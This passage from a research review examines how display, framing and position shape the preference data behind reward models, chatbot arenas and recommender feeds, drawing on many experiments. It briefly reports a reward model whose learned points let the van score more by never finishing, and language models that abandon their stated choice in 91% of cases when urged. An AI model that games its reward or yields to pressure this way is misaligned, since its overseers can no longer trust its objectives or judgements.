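Two further experiments tested the limits of these methods. One trained people on the van game and then had them judge a spaceship game with different points. The other added tunnels that send the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. In this second experiment, the researchers also tried to favour a third rule, change in expected return, which counts where the van ends up, even when that is due to luck.

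| Change | Rule it was meant to favour | People (changed / unchanged) | Choices that fit the rule, unchanged | Choices that fit the rule, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Show the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train people | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
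| Train people, then switch games | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train people, then switch games | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Change the question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Change the question, with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

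Showing the number had a large effect in both directions. Training did too, but the researchers changed the question at the same time. They asked people trained on partial return which path had "the highest score so far", a question about arithmetic rather than preference. The training result therefore shows that people can apply a rule on request, but it is weaker evidence of how training alters a judgement that people still regard as their own.

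Training participants to judge by regret did not carry over to the spaceship task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these participants found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return. But they rated the difficulty of concentrating at only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). They also rated their skill at the calculation at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 in the partial return group, so the rule may instead have been hard to apply. The untrained group already followed regret in 73% of its choices, which left less room for improvement.

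Wording had the weakest effect, and not always the intended one. With tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make choices fit change in expected return better. It did not reliably do so, but it made them fit regret significantly better.

Most of these groups had only nine or ten people, so one or two unusual participants could shift a result, even though the statistical tests compare hundreds of choices. The researchers also excluded many people who misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, 19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment. They had to, because the test works only if participants know the points. But in the training experiment they excluded 9 of 19 people from the unchanged version and only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training. The experiment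 that showed the numbers had about 40 people per group and is the most convincing, although the researchers lost the record of whom they had excluded.

### One set of points, different choices

Every group judging the van had learned the same point values, yet their recorded choices differed. A system that learns from those choices has to assume a rule for how people choose. If people asked about immediate outcomes pick the detour with the coin, but the system assumes they choose by regret, it will infer that coins are worth a long detour.

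The new wording is arguably either a different display or a different question, as with choosing and pricing a bet. Someone can correctly answer, without contradiction, that the detour has the better immediate outcome and that the direct route reflects the better decision. A log that contains only the clips and the clicks does not show which question the person was answering.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because developers can design the interface so that people follow the rule the algorithm assumes. In most of their experiments, the van drove well more often when its reward model was trained on the altered choices. The exception was training people on partial return, which made their choices fit the rule much better, yet the van drove poorly.

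The cause was that the model had too few comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early, so it couldn't determine the overall level of the points. Adding the same number of points to every move raises the partial return of two three-move clips equally, which doesn't affect the choice between them. The model could therefore fit people's choices with the wrong points. Such a change can completely alter the best way to drive, because if every move earns points, the van can score more by never finishing. The driving improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the destination early.

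Raters can also follow a rule without fully agreeing with it. After the experiment, people trained on partial return rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), while those trained on regret gave 6.3. A developer could therefore get consistent data by teaching raters a rule they only partly accept.

The choice between these rules matters little for most chatbot ratings, because a rater compares single answers rather than series of decisions. It matters more for AI agents that work through many steps, where a rater may judge either what the agent has achieved so far or how well it is going about the task.

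### When people know they are training an AI

A notice that choices will train an AI is also part of the display, and it can change what people choose. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything.

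In the first experiment, 213 people accepted or rejected offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. About half of them saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI" and expected to play against that AI later. This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the other group did, but treated larger offers the same way. They may have been hoping for better offers later. In a second experiment, however, people also rejected more low offers when only strangers would face the AI. Rejecting an offer lost them little money in either experiment, because each person received only 5% of the winnings from one randomly chosen round.

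In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), the same researchers report five studies, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Some participants returned for a second session, where the researchers told them their responses would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI before still rejected low offers more often, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit.

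The notice gives people a new reason to reject $2, because the rejection now also affects what a machine learns, so it is not a pure display in the sense used so far. Goldin and Reck's comparison of two displays assumes that the display does not change preferences, but the notice apparently does. If the new behaviour persists, it is also unclear which set of choices an analyst should treat as normal.

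People who only click through a consent form may not change their behaviour. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let participants decide whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read how the training would use their data. Most agreed to contribute, though most did not read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read rejected more unfair offers. But the readers chose to read, so they may already have cared more about fairness. Either way, one log would contain the choices of two groups who behave differently.

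Paid raters usually know what their ratings are for. A reward model trained on their choices may therefore predict what people choose when teaching a machine, which may differ from what they would choose as its users. Some would say the teaching choices are closer to people's values, because people make them on principle and give something up to do so. Others would trust the choices people make when the result affects only them. Preferring either kind of choice is a normative assumption, as it is with choices made in advance and choices made in the moment.

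### Explaining a choice one did not make

A rater's explanation might help interpret a choice if the rater really chose for that reason. Psychologists have tested this by asking people which of two faces they preferred, secretly switching the faces, and asking them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had turned down, an effect known as choice blindness.

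Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used the same deception on people who compare AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of short answers. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed them one answer alone on a new page, told them "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. Participants objected in 18 of these 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

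In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star, and the participant chose the answer that explained the link through the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

| What the participant wrote about the swapped answer | Cases |
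|---|---|
| Objected that it was not the chosen answer | 18 (9%) |
| Gave reasons that match the answer really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Gave reasons that match the answer shown | 42 (21%) |
| Wrote something too vague to trace to either | 71 (35.5%) |

Each participant made a choice before the swap, and in ordinary rating work that choice is the label that goes into the training data. Wu takes the result as a challenge to the assumption that raters have stable preferences, but the experiment does not show that the label was wrong or that the same person would have chosen differently a minute later. The 69 explanations that match the original choice suggest instead that these participants remembered what they had liked and did not look closely at the text in front of them.

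Others may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since nine people who never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that noticing without objecting makes no difference, because the training data would be just as corrupt. This argument holds only if a platform lets the later page overwrite the earlier choice.

The experiment is better evidence about the reasons people give for their choices. In at least 42 cases, people defended an answer they had rejected by citing its content. Wu also found that explanations given after undetected swaps did not differ in length or timing from explanations of people's real choices. A developer who asks raters to justify their choices can't assume that a fluent justification describes how they chose. Raters with more expertise, or with more at stake than in a question about Lucifer, might keep to their original reasons more consistently.

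Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models, which could replace human raters. Nine almost never accepted a calm false statement about which answer they had preferred. When Wu instead stated a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice in 91% of cases.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu separately tested what would happen if many labels were wrong. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from a public dataset, flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels at random, and trained two reward models of different sizes on the result. Wu then measured how well each model predicted the unflipped labels of 8,552 other comparisons.

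Flipping 10% of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, flipping 30% reduced it by 4.5 points, and flipping 50% reduced it by 17.4 points. The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved at about 16% flipped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

The Bradley-Terry model explains why the two measures come apart. Suppose that 80% of raters choose A over B and 20% of the labels flip at random. The data will then show A ahead with

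0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 68%

The score difference that fits these data is 0.75, down from 1.39. A still has the higher score, so a test that only checks which answer ranks first shows no change. Random flips below 50% shrink the difference but don't reverse it, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss a lot of noise. The developer's own test labels would probably contain the same errors and lower the measured accuracy further, but without a clean set of labels, the developer would have nothing to compare that accuracy with.

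Flipping choices does much more damage when the two answers have similar scores. When Wu flipped the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps, almost none of the signal remained, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This matters for display effects because they are most likely to change a choice when a rater finds the two answers nearly equal.

Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same prompt. With half the labels flipped, the labels carried no information about quality, and the model's picks were no better than random ones. Its scores for those picks still rose as it chose from more answers. The scores tended to be higher for longer answers, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

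### Length, formatting and order in public votes

Much of the current evidence on how an answer's appearance affects people's judgments comes from arenas, websites where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *RSI Arena* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, then asked visitors to compare the chatbots' answers. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. The better chatbots may also have written more, so this result does not show that visitors preferred longer answers for their length.

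A far larger sample comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models. They used only the text visible when each vote was cast, and they estimated a separate strength for each model so that headings would not look effective just because strong models used them often. The table gives the increase in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

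| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting in the model | With length and language in the model too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

All the estimates except the small one for code blocks shrink at each step from left to right. Long answers tend to have more of every feature, so the estimate for a feature tested alone includes some of the effect of the others. An 11% increase in the odds raises the chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 52.6%. Length itself added 8.3% in the full analysis. A varied vocabulary added 16.8%, more than any kind of formatting, though it is debatable whether that is style or simply good writing.

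The order of the answers made no measurable difference. The answer listed first in the data won 49.94% of the votes. Earlier studies had found order effects in some settings, with different patterns for people, language models acting as judges and reward models. If the first answer in the French data was always on the same side of the screen, the even split rules out a net preference for that side. Some voters could still favour the answer on the left and others the one on the right, so that the effects cancel out, as they can with Goldin and Reck's frame-defiers.

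Order is also the easiest effect to deal with. Developers can assign the sides at random, as Wu did. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained their reward models, they also entered every comparison a second time with the sides reversed. This stops a model from learning to favour one side, although it can't recover what a person would have chosen if order had not swayed them.

### Correcting for style

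Length and formatting can't be shuffled in this way, because each answer comes with its own. The usual approach is statistical. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it for Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind, and reported that the ranking changed. Arena, as the site is now called, adds style to the Bradley-Terry model in the same way that chess statisticians add an effect for moving first:

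log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × lists + γ₄ × bold

Each style term is the difference between the two answers in a feature such as length. Huang and colleagues divide this difference by the sum of the two values, so 200 words against 100 counts the same as 2,000 against 1,000. The votes determine the γ values and the strengths together. Arena has shown the corrected ranking by default since May 2025.

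Arena later added corrections for emoji and sentiment, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes one for loading time. Of all these features, loading time is the most clearly a display effect, since a slow answer contains the same words as a fast one. Sentiment is a much less clear case. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and Li warn that their analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go together with better answers.

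The correction can affect which chatbot wins. In *RSI Arena*, a chatbot trained by the chipmaker Nvidia scored 1,182 points, and the best one trained by an AI agent scored 1,161. After correction, they scored 1,095 and 1,094. But the correction is an estimate, and the estimated effects differed between two rounds of votes held a week apart. One standard deviation of extra length raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 54% in the first round and to about 60% in the second. Bold type helped only in the first. Some of the difference is chance, since the rounds had only 795 and 1,096 votes, and the chatbots had also changed in between.

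Between the rounds, each agent had received the votes on its chatbot and had three days to retrain it. The median answer of one chatbot grew from 61 tokens, or a few sentences, to 508. Even after the correction for length, its deficit to Nvidia's chatbot fell from 207 points to 35. Its first answers may have been too short to be useful, or a single length term, fitted to typical differences in length, may correct too little for such a large difference.

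In principle, a corrected ranking is a counterfactual prediction of how people would vote if both answers had the same length and formatting, a display that hardly any of them saw. Researchers could test the prediction by giving both answers the same formatting and asking new voters. Length would be harder to equalize, because one answer may be longer because it includes a warning that the other omits. The regression then attributes part of the longer answer's win to its length, and the correction removes points that it earned for the warning.

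Zilinskas and colleagues found that correcting for all their measures moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and one by 48. They compared the original and corrected rankings with outside tests of ability and found no sign that the corrected one measured ability better. But an arena is supposed to measure what people prefer, and people may reasonably prefer a clear answer from a less able model, so this is a weaker objection to the correction than it may seem. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side, so that readers can see how much a model's place depends on whether formatting counts as part of a good answer.

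## Choices logged on online platforms

An arena can shuffle which side each of two answers appears on before visitors vote, whereas a social network or search engine usually orders items deliberately. Its ranking system predicts from earlier behaviour what each person will click or watch, puts those items first, and then records what the person does with them.

On a large platform, the order of a list largely determines which items people choose among, as well as how those items are displayed, because hardly anyone scrolls as far as the thousandth post. A video may get few clicks because people dislike it, or because the platform placed it low in the list or showed it to the wrong people.

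In 2022 the Chinese video app Kuaishou sometimes replaced one video in a user's list with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these random insertions with the app's normal choices for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The average watch ratio, the share of a video's length that a user watched, was 0.336 when the ranking system had chosen the video and 0.133 when it was inserted at random. In an average category, about 73% of the gap arose because people watched the same video for longer when the system had picked the viewer and the moment. The rest arose because the ranking system and the random insertions showed the videos in different proportions. An analyst who used the normal log to measure how much people like cookery videos would therefore partly measure how well the app finds viewers who like them.

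The two sources still agreed on seven of the ten most-watched categories. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the remaining differences by subtracting each user's average watch ratio and then resetting the overall level to match the random insertions. This reduced the error in the category averages by 80%, but it reduced the error in how categories compared with one another by only 21% and did not reliably improve their ranking.

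### Separating attention from appeal

Search engines have a narrower version of the problem. People look at the top of a page more than the bottom, so results near the top get more clicks whatever their merit. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, correct for this with an examination model, which divides a click into two steps:

P(click) = P(seen at that position) × P(click once seen)

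The first probability depends only on the position, and the second only on the result and the person searching. Suppose that result A appears in first place 1,000 times and gets 150 clicks, while result B appears in third place 1,000 times and gets 60. If people look at first place 90% of the time and at third place 30% of the time, the probabilities of a click once seen are

A: 0.150 / 0.90 = 0.167

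B: 0.060 / 0.30 = 0.200

A got more than twice as many clicks as B, but people who see B are more likely to click it. The model predicts that B would get 180 clicks per 1,000 if it were shown in first place.

The reversal depends on the viewing rates. If people looked at third place more than 36% of the time, A would stay ahead. Confirming the reversal would also take more data than the example provides. With 1,000 appearances each, the standard error of the 0.033 difference is about 0.028, so B's lead could easily be chance. With 10,000 each, the standard error would be about 0.009.

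To train a ranking system on clicks, engineers divide each click by the probability that the person saw the result, a method called inverse propensity weighting. If people see the first result 90% of the time and the third 30% of the time, a click in first place counts as 1.1 clicks and a click in third place as 3.3. On average, a relevant result then gets the same credit as it would if everybody saw it.

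Joachims and colleagues use these weights to judge a new ranking from clicks on an old one. They add up the positions at which the new ranking would place the relevant results, so a lower total is better, and estimate the total by

Σ (position in the new ranking / probability of being seen in the old one)

The sum runs over clicked results only, which avoids having to interpret missing clicks. As Oosterhuis (2022) points out in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, a missing click may mean that the person rejected the result or that she never looked at it. The estimate is right on average if the viewing rates are correct and every relevant result had some chance of being seen. Weighting cannot recover clicks on a page that nobody opens. A position that people rarely look at also gets such a large weight that a few stray clicks can distort the total.

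An older method compared each clicked result with the results above it that the person had skipped. These comparisons are fairly accurate, but they always favour the lower result, so a system trained on them tends to reverse the list.

### Why some displays have to be random

An ordinary log does not contain the viewing rates. If A always comes first and B always third, the 150 and 60 clicks fit the rates above, but they would fit equally well if everyone looked at both places and liked A better. To distinguish these two explanations, the platform has to show the same result in different places. If A gets 150 clicks in first place and 50 in third, people look at third place a third as often. This comparison gives only the ratio of the viewing rates, not the 90% or the 30%, but the ratio is enough to rank the results.

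Joachims and colleagues estimated the rates in a small pilot experiment that randomly moved lower results to the top. They could then learn from a search engine's normal logs. The method substantially improved the results of a working search engine.

In simulations from *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025), a model with a separate estimate for every result could not recover the effect of position from a fixed ranking, which has no such swaps. A model that described results by shared features could, because two results with the same features can be treated as one result shown in two positions. This works only if the model is otherwise correct. When its assumptions were wrong, the errors grew as the rankings became less random.

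Random displays give people worse results while the experiment runs, so public datasets of this kind are few and mostly small. *KuaiRand* (2022), which introduced the Kuaishou data, describes an earlier dataset in which 5,400 people each rated ten items drawn at random from 1,000.

Swaps and weights correct for attention, but they do not show why people click. A misleading headline about a scandal may have a high click rate once seen, and the weighting will then move it up the page. Joachims and colleagues note that a richer model could also allow for trust, when people click the top result because they assume the search engine has ranked the best result first. Adding any further motive to the model requires a separate term and evidence for it.

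### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan imagine a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

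In their model, a user looks at one item after another. If an item appeals to her impulsive self, she moves on to the next without thinking. If it does not, her deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to visit at all, knowing that she may not leave when she means to. Four quantities determine what happens:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Value, v | Average benefit of an item to the deliberate self |
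| Span, q | Probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more |
| Moreishness, p | Probability that an item hooks the impulsive self |
| Outside option, W | What the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere |

The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. After that the user stays only as long as her impulsive self keeps her there, for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring no benefit and cost W each. The expected length of a visit and its expected benefit are therefore

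engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the welfare formula gives a negative number, she stays away and both are zero. The table shows some cases with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per visit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 18 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
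| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

When a user's visits grow from five items to nine, an engineer cannot tell from their length whether her welfare has risen to 18 or fallen to 6. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, her visits lengthen until they give her no net benefit, and then she quits altogether, though she had looked like a very keen user in the log right up to that point.

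Moreishness is not always harmful. If the more moreish videos are also better, welfare rises with engagement for a while before it falls. Engagement can also be a poor measure of welfare when impulse plays no part. For example, someone who wants to pair her earphones with her phone would rather watch one good video than five poor ones, though the five keep her longer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or has a longer span and a lower value. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

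Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest data that could help a platform find out which case it is in:

| Data | Sign that impulse is prolonging visits |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction surveys | Satisfaction rises with the length of a visit, then falls |
| Questions about intended use | People stay longer than they wanted to |
| Number of visitors | Visits get longer, but fewer people come |
| Suggested breaks | Many people leave as soon as the feed pauses |
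| Autoplay | Automatic playing adds far more viewing of celebrity gossip than of science videos |

Some of these signs are easy to misuse. For example, a platform that tried only to reduce regretted time could succeed by driving everyone away. Most of the signs also require the platform to ask people questions or change the display to see who leaves, rather than only observe them.

In the model, engagement and welfare can move in opposite directions, but the model does not establish how often they do on any real platform. It also rests on the normative assumption that only what the deliberate self wants counts as welfare. Someone who plans to read about economics and spends the evening on football clips is worse off by this measure, even if she enjoyed herself and would do it again.

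### Inferring mental states from behaviour

In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Raghavan and the economist Jens Ludwig extend the argument to most algorithms that learn from human behaviour. Developers train these algorithms to predict what people do, while hoping to learn what people want or know. Working backwards from behaviour to the mental state behind it requires a theory linking the two. A submarine's crew can turn echoes into distances because physicists know how sound travels through water. Kleinberg and his co-authors think psychologists would have to supply an equivalent theory for clicks.

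Their main evidence comes from an audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, which compared two of its ranking systems. Feed ranks posts from a user's existing friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. For white users in the United States, Feed ranked posts by black friends lower, and for black users it did the reverse. For Hindu users in India, it ranked posts by Muslim friends lower. This remained true after the researchers controlled for the user's interest in the content. When asked, people said they valued posts from both groups about equally.

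People You May Know did not show the same pattern. Kleinberg and Mullainathan attribute the difference to speed, since people scroll through posts almost automatically but think before they add a friend. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison alone would be weak evidence. But in a laboratory version of a recommender system, time pressure seemed to increase the bias, which supports their explanation. Some users may also have given the answer they thought respectable, in which case the survey understated a preference they really had.

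The same problem affects systems that learn from experts. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and a system trained on their diagnoses will also learn their errors. Correcting for this would require a record of how long each radiologist had been working. As far as Kleinberg and Mullainathan know, developers do not usually collect this information.

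They suggest comparing several kinds of behaviour. Clicking is quicker and takes less thought than reading an article to the end or writing a comment. A click is least likely to reveal what people want on posts that get many clicks but few full readings. Giving more weight to slower behaviour would reduce the bias but not remove it, because even a comment can be thoughtless. To estimate what people would do if they deliberated fully, an analyst has to assume how the bias shrinks beyond the range of the data.

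Kleinberg and Mullainathan regard the correction for position as a partial success of this approach. Eye-tracking studies showed that people stop reading once they find something good enough, and engineers built that finding into their models without having to explain the rest of a searcher's thinking.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a more ambitious attempt. Its system records what people do on their computers and uses a language model to group the observations, infer motives from each group, and then infer broader motives from those. For instance, it might infer that a student who uses a chatbot for her homework wants to learn the subject but has too many other commitments. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters scored its conclusions higher than an existing method's for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but slightly lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). In a trial with 12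 people, an assistant guided by these conclusions proposed actions that better met their underlying needs. But an explanation can sound right to people and still be wrong. In Wu's experiment, people readily explained choices they had not made.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what a ranking system showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, which a reverse-chronological feed would have shown.

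Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. They answered questions about each tweet, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The table gives the difference between the engagement ranking and reverse-chronological order, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
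| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of her own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

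The comparison with recent tweets from the same accounts matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. The participants rated the tone of the tweets, but Milli and colleagues got similar results when they used GPT-4, a language model, to rate it instead.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than without it, so by that measure they preferred it. In their answers to the audit, users liked the tweets it selected very slightly more overall but liked its political tweets less. The audit is therefore poor evidence that engagement ranking generally gives people things they do not want, but better evidence that it gives them political tweets they do not want.

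Milli and colleagues next rebuilt each person's timeline from their answers. They scored each of the person's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten. The new timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement ranking. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, so people would have seen less that contradicted their views. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

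Milli and colleagues found that ranking tweets by stated preferences showed readers more posts from their own political side, whereas Agan and colleagues found that relying on stated preferences on Facebook would have brought in more posts from other groups. Perhaps people disapprove of their own reactions to race and religion but stand by their reactions to politics. When Milli and colleagues instead broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the timeline became much less hostile without showing readers more of their own side.

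The rebuilt timeline could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had selected, so a platform with millions to choose from might do better. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They judged tweets one by one in a questionnaire, which is quite different from scrolling. Twitter has since become X and its ranking system has changed, so these results describe only the system of February 2023.

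### Experiments that change the feed

The audit recorded people's reactions to single tweets. Other researchers have changed people's feeds for weeks or months to see how this affects their use of a platform and their opinion of it.

ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, described an experiment in summer 2022 that hid toxic posts and comments from some of 742 Facebook, Twitter and YouTube users for six weeks. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 Facebook, Reddit and X users over six months around the 2024 American election. Some of these rankings favoured posts that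 appeal to both political sides, and one added news from reliable sources.

The fourth experiment took place on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, William Brady and colleagues gave each of 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed them in chronological order, and a "diversified" one reduced the influence of the most extreme and most prolific accounts.

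| Experiment | Change | Effect on use | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMarket | Toxic posts hidden | About 9% less time on Facebook; combined index for three platforms −0.054 SD | Not measured by these figures |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to algorithmic feed | Engagement +0.14 SD | No significant change in well-being |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, pooled | Per day: Facebook −0.37 minutes, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | Experience slightly worse (−0.038 SD) |
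| Northwestern University | Diversified instead of engagement feed | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | More enjoyment after the election |

People's use of a platform and their reported experience did not consistently rise or fall together. Users enjoyed one of the Bluesky feeds more, but a platform that judged the feeds only by likes and shares would have had no reason to prefer it. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the tested rankings increased the time people spent on X but slightly lowered satisfaction across all three platforms. Most of that drop came from the two rankings that added news or challenged political stereotypes. The researchers do not know why, but people may have disliked reading bad news or having their assumptions contradicted.

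Calmer content does not always reduce use, either. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), which moved hostile political posts on X up or down, reports no statistically significant change in the usual measures of engagement. Time on X increased in the later study, which suggests that the platform's own ranking was not even the best at holding people's attention.

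The effects in all these studies are small, and each study has limitations. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Bluesky's users lean left. Because platforms differ, a result from one feed may not apply to another.

In a separate part of the toxic content study, researchers tested why people engage by showing 4,120 people posts of varying toxicity and recording whether they clicked to see the comments. They also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in future. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click, but the effect on the amount they asked for was mixed, and some toxic posts made people worse off by this measure. People can click out of curiosity about a quarrel without wanting to see more quarrels.

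The clicks that push a post up a feed may not come from the people who then see it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that hardly anyone in the Bluesky experiment interacted with toxic posts. Small groups write and share most of them, and a ranking system that counts those groups' reactions spreads the posts to everyone else. The presence of toxic posts in a reader's feed is therefore weak evidence about her own preferences.

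Even the chronological feed, the usual baseline, isn't neutral. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to X's algorithmic feed started following more conservative activists. Users whom the researchers moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. A ranking system can therefore change what people later choose as well as what they see, and many accounts in a chronological feed may be there because an algorithm once recommended them.

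### Clicks or surveys

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to prefer clicks to expert ratings. Joachims and colleagues point out that ratings are expensive, and impossible to collect for some searches, such as those of a person's own files. An expert also has to guess what a searcher meant. Someone who types "python" may want the snake or the programming language, and her click reflects which one she had in mind.

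Clicks are also plentiful. Stray and colleagues recorded 84 million actions on posts, such as likes and shares. Their surveys had 16,823 responses at sign-up, 5,700 before the election and 3,739 at the end. They found no significant difference between those who dropped out and those who stayed. The final survey has less than one response for every 20,000 recorded actions, so nobody could rank a feed of millions of posts from surveys alone.

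A defender of clicks can add that survey answers require no sacrifice. Someone can ask for long articles about foreign policy and never read one, but when she spends an evening on football, she gives up whatever else she could have done with that time. Surveys also have displays, so the Twitter participants might have answered differently if asked which tweets they would miss or which ones everybody should see.

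A click may take so little effort that it reveals hardly anything about what a person prefers. People open a post because they are curious or bored, or because it came first. Weighting can correct for the order of posts, but not for curiosity or boredom. Clicks are probably most informative when someone is looking for a particular thing and will soon know whether they have found it, as in a search for a train time. They are less informative in an endless feed, where the next item starts before the person has decided whether they want it.

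Kleinberg and Mullainathan propose that a platform survey a small sample of users, learn which kinds of engagement go with satisfaction for which kinds of people and content, and use the result to interpret everyone's clicks. If 50-year-olds regret most of the snacks they buy on impulse and young athletes do not, a shop could treat the same purchase differently in each group. The method works only if the relation between behaviour and satisfaction stays the same outside the survey. This condition is hard to meet because once the platform changes its ranking, people will click on different things, under a display that the survey did not cover.

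## How well models predict choices under displays they have not seen

A platform planning to change its ranking, or a firm planning to change its pension form, would like to know what people will choose under the new display. A model trained on recorded choices can make a prediction. Researchers test the model by hiding some choices from it during training and then comparing its predictions with those choices. A good score proves different things depending on which choices they hid.

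| What the model has not seen | Example from the pension plan |
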